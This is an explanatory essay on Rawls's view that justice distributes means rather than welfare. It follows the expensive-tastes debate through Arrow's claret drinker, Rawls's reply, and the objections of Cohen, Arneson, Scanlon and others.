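# Means or welfare: Rawls's social division of responsibility and the problem of expensive tastes

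## What the dispute is about: means, welfare and fair shares

Distributive justice concerns how a society should divide benefits and burdens among its members. Judging whether a division is fair requires some measure of what each person has, and philosophers disagree about which measure to use. One candidate is welfare, or how well a person's life goes for them. Another is means, which are the rights, opportunities and money that people use in living whatever life they have chosen. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) chose means. He held that a just society owes its members fair shares of means, and that members are responsible for fitting their aims to those shares. He called this arrangement a social division of responsibility. An awkward consequence of his view is that people with expensive tastes, who need more means than others to reach the same level of welfare, have no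 claim to a larger income on that account.

The two measures can lead to different distributions in the same case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What is Equality?*, imagined a wealthy father with several children, one of them blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants his children to be equal in welfare, he should divide his money to make their welfare as equal as possible, which will probably mean leaving extra to both the blind child and the playboy. If he wants them to be equal in resources, he may have to split the estate evenly, unless eyesight also counts as a resource.

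Amartya Sen's 1979 Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?*, put the question in the form that later writers took up. G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, made it more precise by asking what should count fundamentally, rather than merely as a cause of, or evidence for, something else. Two officials who collect the same income figures would still disagree about fairness if one treated income as a rough sign of how happy people are and the other treated it as part of what justice distributes.

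### Rawls's two principles

Rawls set out his theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and restated the parts most relevant here in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, an essay in Sen and Williams's (1982) collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. The theory applies to what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution and the system of property, which together form one system that assigns rights and duties and influences who gets what from social cooperation. It does not cover smaller questions, such as how to divide a cake or write a will, and Rawls left open whether his measure of fair shares would suit them.

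Rawls looked for principles for the basic structure by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society, their talents or their aims. He called this imagined situation the original position, and argued that the parties to it would settle on two principles. The liberty principle gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties that everyone can have at once. The other principle governs social and economic inequalities. It requires that better positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls called this last requirement the difference principle.

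Liberty takes priority over fair opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. A government may not, for instance, take the vote away from some citizens in exchange for higher wages, even if this would make every one of them richer.

The difference principle applies once liberty and opportunity are secure. Suppose that equal pay would give everyone 20,000 a year, moderate taxes would give the worst-paid group 25,000 and the best-paid 80,000, and low taxes would give them 22,000 and 200,000. The difference principle selects moderate taxes, because the worst-paid group gets more under them than under either alternative. Economists call this kind of rule maximin because it maximises the minimum. If two systems tie at the bottom, a refinement that Sen called leximin compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on.

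Rawls wanted to maximise the worst-off group's share of means, but Sen remarked that people often credited him with raising their welfare. Economists took up the maximin rule fairly readily, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, they needed longer to see that Rawls had not meant it for utilities (their word for measures of welfare). He defined the least advantaged as those with the lowest share of means over a complete life. Some people born into that group may well leave it, but Rawls did not count the chance of leaving as one of the goods in their share.

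### The two moral powers and the five primary goods

Rawls based his list of means on a view of citizens as having two capacities, which he called moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to honour fair terms of cooperation. A plumber exercises it by declaring cash earnings that the tax office would never have found. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning the final aims, attachments and projects that a person takes to make life worthwhile. A nun who loses her faith, leaves her order and takes up medicine has revised hers. Rawls held that citizens' highest interest lies in developing and using these two powers, and that their interest in their current aims, though real, ranks below that.

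Primary goods are the social conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need for this, whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls's 1982 essay has five kinds, with a reason for each:

1. The basic liberties include freedom of thought, conscience and association, the liberty and integrity of the person, the protections of the rule of law, and political liberties. Without them people could not develop and use either of the moral powers.
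2. Freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities, let people pursue their final aims. They also let people act on a decision to change those aims.
3. The powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility give scope to people's capacities for self-government and for social life.
4. Income and wealth have exchange value, so that people can use them, directly or indirectly, to achieve a very wide range of ends.
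5. The social bases of self-respect are those features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth and to pursue their aims with confidence.

The last item covers only the institutional conditions of self-respect, so a society that provides them has done its part even if some of its members think poorly of themselves.

In a society that satisfies Rawls's two principles, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair opportunity, so people can differ lastingly only in office, in income and wealth, or in the social bases of self-respect. Comparing people who hold different mixtures of these requires an index, a single ranking of who has more. Rawls mostly put that problem aside and worked with what he called the simplest form of his principles, in which the difference principle covers only income and wealth. He also postponed the question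 of disability by assuming that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range.

Citizens could accept such a list without sharing the same aims. Rawls assumed that people in a free society will hold conflicting conceptions of the good that no common scale can rank. A Carmelite and a racing driver will disagree about what makes a life go well, but they may still agree that each of them needs freedom of conscience and an income. Anyone can check whether they have these without inquiring into their state of mind.

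Rawls changed his grounds for the list of primary goods. In 1971 he described them as "things that every rational man is presumed to want", which reads like a claim about human psychology. In 1982 he conceded that the book had been ambiguous and said that the list depends on the conception of citizens as having the two moral powers. A survey of what people usually want would therefore not settle what belongs on it.

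### The main positions

Cohen wrote about poor people in Britain who suffer from the cold in winter, and a variation on his example helps explain the vocabulary. Edith and Joan are pensioners in the same town, with the same pension and the same winter fuel allowance.

A resourcist judges shares by the means people have, whatever welfare they draw from them. Edith and Joan have equal means, so a resourcist who looks only at their money sees nothing unfair. Rawls and Dworkin are both resourcists, but they count different things as means. Rawls's list includes only social goods. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, points out that Dworkin counted internal resources, such as bodily and mental powers, as well as external ones.

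A welfarist judges shares by the welfare people get, or by their opportunity for it. If Joan is miserable at a temperature that Edith finds pleasant, a welfarist has a reason to give Joan more for fuel. Utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the most total welfare, are the best-known welfarists, but a welfarist can instead aim for equal welfare.

Cohen distinguished two meanings of "welfare" in these debates. It can mean enjoyment, or more broadly an agreeable state of consciousness. It can also mean the satisfaction of preferences, which requires only that the world be as the person wants it to be. If Joan wants her grandson abroad to recover from an illness, and he does but she never finds out, her preference is satisfied even though his recovery brings her no enjoyment.

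Sen proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. His examples include moving about, getting enough nourishment, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. Suppose that Joan and Edith receive equal allowances, but Joan's house is so draughty that her allowance heats one room while Edith's heats three. Joan then lacks a capability that Edith has, even if Joan is cheerful and hardly minds the cold. When the same means do less for one person than for another, philosophers call this a conversion difference. Sen gave most attention to disability, but he thought that climate, location, work conditions and even body size produce such differences throughout the population.

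Luck egalitarianism is the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. For a luck egalitarian, it therefore matters how Joan came to be cold. If she bet her fuel money on a horse, she has no complaint of justice against Edith. If she was born with poor circulation, she has suffered bad brute luck, meaning luck that does not result from a gamble she could have avoided. Dworkin distinguished brute luck from the luck of the gambler, which he called option luck, though he rejected the luck egalitarian label.

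Luck egalitarianism is mainly a view about which shortfalls call for redress, so its supporters still have to decide what to measure. Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, chose welfare, which he understood as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm and well-informed reflection. He pictured each person's possible lives as a branching tree of choices, where each path has an expected amount of preference satisfaction. Two people have equal opportunity for welfare when their best paths have the same expected value, their second-best paths do too, and so on. People also differ in how well they can see their options and stick to a plan, and Arneson held that their options must make up for these differences unless they are themselves responsible for them.

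Cohen thought welfare was too narrow. He proposed equal access to advantage instead. Advantage includes welfare and resources, but he admitted that he could not say systematically what else it includes. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a weak or slow-witted person may have the same opportunities as others but be unable to get much out of them.

### From 1971 to 2004

The economist Kenneth Arrow was an early critic of Rawls's measure. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (May 1973), he described a man who is desperate without old claret, asked about the costs of living with haemophilia, and doubted that one could combine several primary goods in an index. Much of the later literature grew out of these remarks, which take up about a page. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon argued that the standards of well-being we use in moral judgements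 are objective and do not depend on a person's own tastes.

Sen gave his lecture in May 1979. In 1981 Dworkin published a two-part article, attacking equality of welfare in the first part and defending equality of resources in the second. He wanted people's shares to reflect their ambitions but not their natural endowments, so someone who saves or works more may end up with more. Rawls published his answer to Arrow about expensive tastes in 1982, and said in it that he believed his view now agreed with Scanlon's.

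In articles published in 1989, Arneson and Cohen each argued that one can accept much of what Rawls and Dworkin had said against equal welfare without adopting their measures. Elizabeth Anderson, an opponent of luck egalitarianism, introduced that name in 1999 in *What Is the Point of Equality?*. She argued that egalitarians should care about whether people stand in relations of equality, not about how to correct for luck.

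In 1989 Cohen denied that people should be compensated for disadvantages they choose. In *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), a reply to Dworkin, he made an exception for what he called judgemental tastes, which people hold because they judge the object to be valuable rather than merely liking it. According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), a person who has chosen an expensive taste of this sort may therefore have a claim to compensation.

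## The bread-and-beans eater and the wine lover: Rawls's argument

Arrow introduced the claret drinker while discussing a problem in welfare economics. Anyone who wants to help the worst-off has to identify them by comparing people's positions, and many economists doubted that anyone could compare two people's satisfaction. Utilitarians usually avoided the problem by assuming that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income. Rawls criticised them for this, but Arrow thought Rawls's own approach was similar, since an index of primary goods also ignores how differently people respond to what they have. Suppose one person is satisfied with water and soy flour, while another is "desperate without pre-phylloxera clarets and plovers' eggs". On Rawls's measure, they are equally well off if they have the same income. (Phylloxera is an insect that ruined most of Europe's vineyards in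 the later nineteenth century, so pre-phylloxera clarets were old and scarce.) Arrow acknowledged that the comparison might seem facetious, and then turned to the example of the haemophiliac.

Rawls replied to Arrow in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, using different foods in the example. One person is now content with milk, bread and beans, and the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls also changed the objection slightly. In his version, the critic says that a theory based only on income implies that the two diners are equally satisfied, which is plainly false. Arrow's complaint had been that the theory implies they are equally well off. Rawls could easily reject the first claim, because he had never meant a share of primary goods to measure psychological well-being. He accepted the second for purposes of justice. The remaining question is whether it is fair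 to give both diners the same income, knowing that one of them will be miserable on it.

### The reply in steps

Rawls's answer takes up about a paragraph, and it runs as follows.

1. Citizens have some part in forming and cultivating their ends and preferences. A critic who thinks it unjust to leave the wine lover with an ordinary share seems to suppose that preferences are cravings that simply happen to people. Rawls objected that this treats citizens as passive carriers of desires.
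2. In a society that follows Rawls's principles, everybody knows that the principles hold citizens responsible for their ends. The wine lover could have known, while he was acquiring his taste, that it would bring him no extra income.
3. Rawls presumed that people with modest tastes had gradually learned to want what they could afford on the income they had reason to count on.
4. If the wine lover gets more, these people get less. Rawls thought it unfair to charge them in order to spare others the consequences of "their lack of foresight or self-discipline".

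The second step proves less than it may seem to, because public knowledge of a rule isn't enough to make it fair. If it were, a public rule that gave a supplement to people with expensive tastes would be fair too, since the wine lover would have formed his taste expecting the supplement and the bean eater would always have known that he would have to contribute. Public knowledge can remove people's complaint that they were caught out, but only in what Rawls called a well-ordered society, where everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do, and where the main institutions satisfy them. If a country adopted Rawls's principles tomorrow, many of its people would have formed their tastes under other rules.

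Rawls generalised the reply into the social division of responsibility. Society, by which he meant all the citizens acting together, has to protect everyone's basic liberties, keep opportunities fair, and see that each person gets a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations accept responsibility for revising and adjusting their ends in view of the means they can expect, "given their present and foreseeable situation". Because this responsibility extends to associations, an opera company that cannot support itself through ticket sales is in much the same position as the wine lover.

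This arrangement also protects the wine lover. Nobody may ask him to show that claret is worth caring about before he receives his share, and he may spend all of it on wine. But the strength of his desire gives him no claim to a larger share. Rawls compared this with religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people object to their neighbours' religion.

The rule also covers only claims on the basic structure. Rawls remarked that people compare one another differently for different purposes, as when friends choose birthday presents by what will please and doctors look at medical need. This matters for an example of Arneson's that Venezia (2007) uses against Rawls in *Bienes sociales primarios versus utilidad*. Sally longs to play baseball and needs a $5 glove, while her sister Judy longs just as much to play the piano and needs one that costs $800. Their parents buy both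 and hardly seem to have treated Sally unfairly. Rawls could agree, because parents know and love their children and he was not offering a rule for families. The example counts against him only if citizens owe each other what parents owe their children.

### Three assumptions

Rawls said that the idea of holding citizens responsible for their ends is plausible only on certain assumptions, and he set out three.

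Rawls's argument first assumes that citizens can regulate and revise their ends and preferences in light of the primary goods they expect to have. Rawls took this ability to be part of the moral power to form and revise a conception of the good. If the wine lover could not moderate his demands, there would be no point in asking him to.

Rawls then said that there must also be workable criteria for comparing people, which the public can apply, if possible easily. A tax office can check a man's income, but it would largely have to take his word for how badly he misses claret, and he would have a reason to exaggerate. According to Venezia, Rawls had argued in 1975 that a welfare standard would encourage people to develop expensive tastes, or to pretend to have them. Venezia accepts the point but considers it a practical problem rather than a real moral objection. Rawls did not separate the two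 so sharply, and described comparing people for purposes of justice as a moral and practical problem.

The third assumption is that citizens accept, at least implicitly, the ideal of the person behind the principles, that of a free and equal citizen with the two moral powers. Rawls thought that without this acceptance they would be less willing to take responsibility as he required. People who regarded their own tastes as afflictions would probably experience the arrangement as a refusal of help.

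Critics have concentrated on the first assumption, which is the easiest to attack with examples. The other two matter just as much, because the fact that people can change their tastes does not show what society should measure. Someone could agree that the wine lover can drink less and still think that justice is about how well people's lives go.

### Two formulas

Rawls used a pair of formulas to show what his measure leaves out. He took the first from Arrow's later work, and used it to describe how citizens would compare each other in a utilitarian society:

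w = u(x, y)

Here x lists a person's circumstances, such as income, property, rights and opportunities, and y lists the person's natural abilities, skills, tastes and final ends. The function u turns the two lists into w, the person's overall satisfaction. All citizens use the same function, so they agree about who is better off, although they may be unable to say by how much.

The second formula, which Rawls put in a footnote, describes comparisons in a society that follows his own principles:

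g = f(x, p)

In this one, x lists the primary goods a person holds, and g is the resulting index number. p replaces y and describes citizens only as free and equal moral persons who can cooperate with others over a complete life. Rawls assumed that all citizens have these features to at least the minimum sufficient degree, so p is the same for everyone. Two people with the same x must therefore have the same g.

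Suppose the two diners have the same liberties and opportunities and an income of 20,000 each. Suppose also that each diner's satisfaction equals their income divided by the cost of the life they want, which is 10,000 for the bean eater and 30,000 for the wine lover. In the simplest form of Rawls's theory, g can be income alone.

| | Income | w (satisfaction) | g (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean eater, equal incomes | 20,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
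| Wine lover, equal incomes | 20,000 | 0.67 | 20,000 |
| Bean eater, after a transfer of 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Wine lover, after a transfer of 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |

Someone who wants equal welfare will see in the first two rows that w is higher for the bean eater, and will move money from the bean eater to the wine lover until the figures match. Rawls's formula doesn't include what each diner's preferred life costs. Under the formula, neither diner has a complaint when their incomes are equal, but the bean eater has one after the transfer.

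A utilitarian who wanted the greatest total satisfaction, and who could compare amounts of satisfaction as well as levels, would not make this transfer either. As Arrow noted, adding up satisfactions favours whoever gets the most out of extra wealth, and in this example a given sum brings the bean eater three times as much satisfaction as it brings the wine lover. A theory that aims at equal welfare is the most likely to favour the wine lover.

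The first formula looks odd from the wine lover's point of view. His tastes are part of y, and everyone ranks all combinations of x and y on one scale. He must therefore agree that the bean eater's situation, tastes included, is better than his, and that he would do well to become more like the bean eater. Rawls called people who think this way "bare persons". They are ready to drop any attachment for the promise of a higher place in the public ranking. Arrow himself was uneasy about reducing individuals to a list of qualities, though he said he could not articulate the worry well.

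Rawls also tells the wine lover to adjust, but this is a different demand because the wine lover decides, by his own standards, what to give up. If he drinks one superb bottle a year and is somewhat unhappy the rest of the time, he may still believe that his life is better than the bean eater's, and there is no public ranking on which it counts as worse.

Besides tastes, the constant p removes illness and disability from the comparison, which is why Arrow's haemophiliac is a harder case for Rawls than Arrow's claret drinker. It also removes differences in people's ability to revise their ends, so a person who can change his habits in a week has the same entry under p as one who can barely change them at all.

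### Tastes from childhood and sudden price rises

Suppose the wine lover grew up in a château where his parents served claret at dinner from the time he was twelve. He has shown no lack of foresight, since children do not plan their tastes around their expected incomes. Rawls discussed such cases in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and made no exception for them. As Venezia reports, he held that people are responsible for their tastes whether or not those tastes arose from choice, and that coping with the preferences our upbringing leaves us is a normal part of being human.

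Rawls's argument requires that people be able to do something about their tastes now, not that they chose them freely. The dispute is over how much they can do and how burdensome it is. Venezia argues that people have only partial control over their preferences, and Scanlon had similar doubts. Venezia adds that even complete control would not settle the matter, because reshaping a taste is a burden, and if other people gave a man the taste, it seems unfair to make him carry that burden alone.

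In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice* (1995), Arneson distinguishes plans of life from values. People can choose a plan of life, meaning a set of goals they pursue to realise their values. They cannot choose their values in the same way, because values depend on judgement. A very poor peasant may sensibly limit his plans to keeping his family alive, but his poverty gives him no reason to think that great music is worth less. He can decide to reflect carefully on the question, but he cannot decide in advance what conclusion the reasons will lead him to.

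The wine lover can resolve to drink claret at Christmas and beer for the rest of the year, but he cannot simply resolve to believe that beer is as good. After he has adjusted his plans, he will probably still be less satisfied than the bean eater. Rawls's argument allows for this, because he never promised that everyone could reach the same level of welfare on a fair share. He relied on people's capacity to take responsibility for their ends and to moderate the claims they make on their institutions, and the wine lover can do both even if he still misses claret.

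If someone's demands are compulsive and he cannot moderate them, Rawls's first assumption is false of him. The philosopher Norman Daniels, defending Rawls, proposed that society should respond to serious failures of rationality with care that restores the person's capacity for choice, instead of paying to satisfy whatever ends he has. Arneson replies that such care may be an inefficient way to help. He also objects to the threshold. Two people may both count as capable of choosing their ends, although one does it easily and the other does it badly because he was born with weaker powers of reasoning or grew up too easily swayed by the culture around him. The constant p gives them the same entry, and Arneson thinks a theory of justice should take the difference into account even if governments can do little about it.

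Arrow's choice of wine is another test of the argument, because an Englishman who learned to love Bordeaux in 1855 had no reason to expect that an insect would wreck the vineyards and make the older vintages scarce. If he could afford his taste when he formed it, he was not imprudent. Under Rawls's arrangement he must still adjust because his situation has changed, but this requirement can't be justified by saying that he should have foreseen the change.

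The bean eater's modest tastes may not be the result of prudence. Rawls says that people with modest tastes have "presumably" adjusted them, and some have. A woman who gave up wine at twenty-five because she could not afford it would have good reason to resent paying for someone who kept drinking it. But someone who has always liked beans has made no sacrifice for others to respect.

Venezia makes the related point that the cost of satisfying a preference depends partly on how many other people share it. He imagines a student with the same wish to study biology in two societies, one where most people want that career and one where only a few do. The cost of satisfying the wish differs between the two societies, and so does the student's welfare. Venezia considers this morally arbitrary. He also suspects that the argument about expensive tastes owes much of its appeal to examples about gourmet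 food, and that people would be more reluctant to tell an aspiring scientist to want something cheaper.

He is probably right about the gourmet food, but the biology student is a less clear case against primary goods, because Rawls's list of them includes access to occupations. If she cannot train because her family is poor, she can complain of unequal opportunity without mentioning her welfare. The objection still holds if opportunities are fair and the training is expensive only because few people want it, since Rawls would then have to tell her, as he tells the wine lover, that she is responsible for adjusting her aims to her means.

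### Foresight and the luck egalitarian

If the wine lover has no claim to compensation because he lacked foresight, then a person who acquired the same taste through no fault of his own would seem to have one. Cohen drew this conclusion in 1989, and held that the appeal to foresight therefore supports equal opportunity for welfare rather than primary goods. In his essay, Arneson likewise rules out compensation for expensive tastes for which it is reasonable to hold a person responsible, but allows it in principle for others.

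Rawls's remarks about effort add to the difficulty. In *A Theory of Justice* he rejected effort as a basis for reward because, he argued, even the willingness to try depends on a happy family and favourable social circumstances, and nobody can tell how much of a person's effort is to their own credit. Cohen asked why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, when people who are partly responsible for their expensive tastes must bear the whole cost.

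One possible answer is that Rawls treats the two cases alike. His principles do not pay people for trying hard, and they do not pay or fine them for their tastes, so the bean eater gets no bonus for self-discipline and the wine lover loses no income for lacking it. The bean eater still ends up with more welfare, as Cohen could point out, but that counts as a reward only if society is distributing welfare, and Rawls denied that it was. Rawls can use this defence only if he stops citing improvidence as the reason the wine lover gets no more.

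### Two readings of Rawls on responsibility

Arneson takes Rawls to start from the idea that justice compensates people for misfortune. He relies on a passage in *A Theory of Justice* about "deep" inequalities, which affect people's chances from the start of life. He contrasts these with shallow inequalities, which arise later through processes that voluntary choice influences. On this reading, the social division of responsibility is supposed to follow a division that already exists in people's lives, making them responsible for what they choose and society responsible for the rest. Arneson admits that he might be making too much of the passage, but he thinks the contrast is worth considering whether or not it was central for Rawls.

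Read this way, the theory falls short of its own aim. Arneson imagines two people with identical talents and equally good childhoods. One chooses a life plan that brings a high income, and the other chooses one that brings a low income. The difference principle may then transfer money from the first to the second, although they differ only in their choices. It also does nothing further for people who have a fair share of means but choose ruinous ends, even if they chose badly because of weaknesses they could not help. Arneson called this "individualism with a vengeance".

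He thought the phrase "division of responsibility" could also mislead, because more responsibility on one side need not mean less on the other. Two people who could easily have chosen better ends are responsible for their choice, but society may still owe them something for the result if it failed in a duty to improve the conditions in which they chose.

Rawls can also be read as starting with the rules and deriving responsibility from them. Flatmates who split the rent equally and buy their own food do not first ask whether the one who likes steak chose to like it. If the split is fair, he pays for his own steak. On this reading, the wine lover is responsible for his shortfall because he has received a fair share under rules that apply to everyone.

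Blake and Risse (2004), in *Two Models of Equality and Responsibility*, defend Rawls along these lines against Arneson and the economist John Roemer. They distinguish direct theories of justice, which build moral significance into their account of the good to be distributed, from indirect theories, whose account of the good matters morally only in a specific context and with the help of further argument. Primary goods fit the second description, since Rawls proposed them only for comparing citizens' claims on the basic structure. If that is right, primary goods are not a defective measure just because they fail to match ordinary judgements about who is to blame for what.

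White (2016), in *Justice and Solidarity*, questions the luck egalitarian's starting point because he doubts that anyone can work out an account of personal responsibility for outcomes without a prior theory of justice. The wine lover's case shows why one might agree. His dissatisfaction results from his taste, but also from the price of claret and his income. To single out his taste as his responsibility, one must already believe that the price and the income are fair. Kniess (2018), in *A Social Division of Responsibility for Health*, reaches a similar view in discussing health. He finds that holding people responsible for choices society could reasonably have expected them to avoid is an indeterminate standard, and builds on Rawls's division instead.

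Arneson anticipated this kind of defence and answered it with an example about car insurance. In a no-fault scheme, every driver must buy insurance, and the fund pays for accidents whoever caused them. If two drunk drivers cause an expensive crash, sober drivers share the bill. The sober drivers are "responsible" in the sense that they have to pay, though nobody could blame them. Arneson accepts that a society may have good reasons to separate these two senses of the word, for instance because the scheme is cheap to run. He still thinks that, other things being equal, it is fairer in itself for people who harm themselves through their faulty conduct to bear the cost.

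One can grant this and still side with Rawls about the man from the château. His conduct was not faulty, so Arneson's principle gives no reason to charge him for his taste. But the bean eater's conduct was not faulty either, and the wine lover must go without claret unless the bean eater helps pay for it. Since neither is to blame, something other than blame has to decide between them, and equal shares of means are at least a candidate.

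Rawls's words support both readings. "Lack of foresight or self-discipline" sounds like blame, while the emphasis on public knowledge and legitimate claims suggests fair rules. His later work leans towards the second reading. Cohen noted that a 1986 typescript put less weight on people's control over their tastes and more on the appropriateness of holding them accountable, and the remark about upbringing in *Political Liberalism* is hard to reconcile with a theory that compensates for bad luck. The reading based on rules also fits the cases of childhood tastes and ruined vineyards better. On that reading, the phrase about foresight seems to explain why people with modest tastes would resent paying, rather than to justify the rules.

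Rawls then has to show on other grounds that fairness should be judged by people's shares of means, and Arneson thinks he cannot. If ways of life are so different that nobody can rank them, we have no basis for saying that a sick, destitute and illiterate person probably has a worse life than a healthy, rich and educated one, and so no obvious reason to redistribute between them. If people can make such judgements, it seems fetishistic to compare only people's means and ignore what the means are for.

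Rawls's essay suggests a reply in its account of needs. Primary goods are what people need as citizens, and we can tell that a destitute person lacks them without assessing his life as a whole. The wine lover does not need claret in this sense, because he can vote, hold a job, keep his agreements and reconsider his aims without it. He may still say that he needs it, and perhaps he does in the everyday sense of the word.

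## The man who would rather build a temple than eat: respect for people as choosers of ends

The wine lover is easy to turn away because few people think claret matters much. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) chose a man whose project is harder to dismiss: he would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, say a temple. Suppose strangers could help him either to eat properly or to build, either would burden them equally, and he would prefer help with building. Scanlon held that the man's claim to help with food is still stronger. In his view, the strength of a claim on strangers depends on what the interest is, and need not match the importance the claimant gives it.

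Scanlon allowed that the man might have some claim to help with the temple, since it means so much to him, but denied that this claim has the weight of a claim to food. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review of Scanlon's essays, Darwall adds that the issue is what the man can legitimately demand from people who have no special tie to him and may not share his religion, not what a benevolent person would want for someone. A brother who loves the man may well decide to buy him stone.

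### Urgency and strength of preference

Scanlon used "urgency" to mean the importance an interest has when people make claims on one another. May (1995), in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*, explains that an objective standard like Scanlon's can conflict with a person's tastes and interests even after he has corrected his factual mistakes and made his preferences consistent. The temple builder therefore cannot establish that his claim is urgent by showing that he has thought carefully and knows what malnutrition does to the body.

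Scanlon had wanted such a standard since his student days, when he read a lot of welfare economics and game theory. He told Foisneau in *The path to What We Owe to Each Other* that he loved the techniques but was frustrated that the conclusions depended so heavily on whatever preferences one started with.

To judge how urgent a benefit is, we ask why a person could want it and place the reason under a familiar heading, such as health, material comfort, status or security. Health generally ranks above amusement, but urgency also depends on how well the person is already doing under that heading, whether the benefit is an efficient way to do better, and what alternatives there are. A free afternoon for a woman who has nursed her father for months without a break may be more urgent than a second opinion on a healthy man's cough. A hungry man has no substitute for food, but he can worship without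 a new building. The temple builder may answer that his god has commanded a building and will accept nothing else, but that is true only from the point of view of his own beliefs.

Scanlon also distinguished central interests, which almost anyone must have, from peripheral ones, which a person may have or lack through choice or chance. Eating is a central interest, while drinking old claret and building a temple are peripheral, even for someone who devotes their life to them.

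This gave Scanlon a different reason for refusing to subsidise expensive tastes than Rawls, who appealed to people's control over them. Scanlon saw that if control were the whole point, how someone acquired a taste would matter, and he thought it made no difference to the strength of the claim. On May's reconstruction of his alternative, if it makes sense to ask whether someone chose a taste, then it is an interest he might not have had, so it is peripheral and normally lacks urgency. We can decide what the temple builder is due without finding out whether he chose his faith or learned it from his mother, and without solving the problem of free will.

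The argument is too simple as it stands. A man with a rare allergy might easily not have needed a special diet, but his need is still urgent because it falls under the general interest in health. How urgent an interest seems therefore depends heavily on how broadly we describe it. Building this particular temple is peripheral, but living by one's religion is much more central, and billions of people would recognise it as important. Even so, this broader interest supports freedom to worship, and perhaps a plain room to worship in, but not a temple, much as the general interest in eating supports a decent diet but not plovers' eggs.

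Scanlon offered two accounts of what a ranking of interests by urgency is. On the naturalist account, roughly, some interests in fact matter more in human life than others, and the ranking reflects this. On the conventionalist account, people construct the ranking for use in moral argument. Rawls, in his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, quotes Scanlon's description of this constructed ranking as the best available standard of justification that is "mutually acceptable to persons whose preferences diverge".

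The temple builder has more reason to resent the naturalist account, since it implies that he is wrong about what matters. Under the conventionalist account, his neighbours don't have to judge that. They need only point out that people of every religion and none could accept a duty to feed the hungry, but many of them could not accept a duty to build for his god. But the ranking may then vary with the group's membership. In a valley where everyone worships the same god, a temple might be as acceptable a public expense as a granary. Rawls placed himself nearer to the conventionalist account, although he did not want to call his use of primary goods a convention. He based that use on the conception of citizens as free and equal, which is meant to hold even in the valley.

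### The argument from respect

The man's need for food is more urgent than his wish for a temple, but a welfarist may still ask why a society that cares about him should not do what would satisfy him. Rawls appeals to respect for citizens as people who form, revise and pursue their own ends. Such respect rules out two policies that a well-meaning government might adopt.

Under a policy of compensation, the government would pay each person according to what his ends cost. The temple builder would get his stone because he would otherwise be miserable. As with the wine lover, Rawls would object that this treats the man as a passive carrier of desires, as if his faith were a condition he suffered from. Sen and Williams make a similar complaint in their introduction, where they write that utilitarians see persons as the locations of their utilities, who count as individuals no more than individual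 petrol tanks do in a study of national petroleum consumption. Someone who wants equal welfare does distinguish one person from another, but he too records nothing about each person except his level of welfare.

A government could instead ration help by merit. A committee would ask whether the man's theology was sound and his design beautiful, and might fund the temple while refusing a gardener who wants to grow the world's largest marrow. The committee would treat both men as people with reasons for what they do, but it would also judge their lives, and citizens who disagree deeply about what makes life worthwhile would all have to live under its decisions. Rawls held that conceptions of the good are equally worthy only in the sense that society does not evaluate them at all. He made an exception for ends that conflict with justice, so a man whose aim is to oppress others can expect no help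 with it.

A government that gives each person a fair share of means can avoid both mistakes. The temple builder may live on porridge and spend the rest of his share on the temple. He does not have to prove that he would be miserable without it, or that his god exists.

This argument is stronger against rationing by merit than against compensation. Rawls's remark about passive carriers of desires applies to someone who says that the man cannot help what he wants. But a welfarist can accept that the man is the author of his faith and propose to help him for that reason, since he has judged, on reflection, that the temple matters more than his health. Dworkin's point that people identify with their tastes, and do not see them as misfortunes, is a greater difficulty for her.

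Scanlon had another reply, which Darwall brings out. If claims grow with the importance people attach to things, then people who attach inordinate importance to minor concerns can make excessive demands on everyone else. The temple is hardly a minor concern, but it raises the same danger on a larger scale. A man who barely cares whether he eats but cares without limit about his temple could claim his neighbours' labour until it was finished, leaving them less for their own projects. Respect for people as choosers has to cover the neighbours as well as the temple builder, and this version of the argument works even if nobody is treating him as passive.

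### Conviction and religious toleration

Rawls supported his view by comparing desires with convictions. A compelling desire, he wrote, does not show that satisfying it would be proper, just as a strong conviction does not show that what is believed is true. Toleration already works this way. In a town where nine hundred people abhor a sect whose hundred members are rather casual about attending their own chapel, adding up the strength of feeling on each side would favor closing the chapel. A tolerant town does not count the nine hundred people's disgust at all. Rawls said that preferences for limiting other people's basic liberties are never counted, however many people hold them.

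The analogy has a gap, because the temple builder is not trying to stop anyone else from worshipping. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They suggest that his desire about his own reading may deserve more weight than his stronger desire about hers. One could accept this, and toleration with it, and still think that strength of feeling matters in a person's own affairs.

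But the man is asking for other people's money, so the temple is their concern too. Some taxpayers will think he worships a false god. If the strength of their disgust cannot justify a tax to suppress his religion, it is hard to see why the strength of his devotion should justify a tax to promote it. The argument from toleration does not prove that intensity never creates a claim, but anyone who wants to count intensity on only one side has to explain why.

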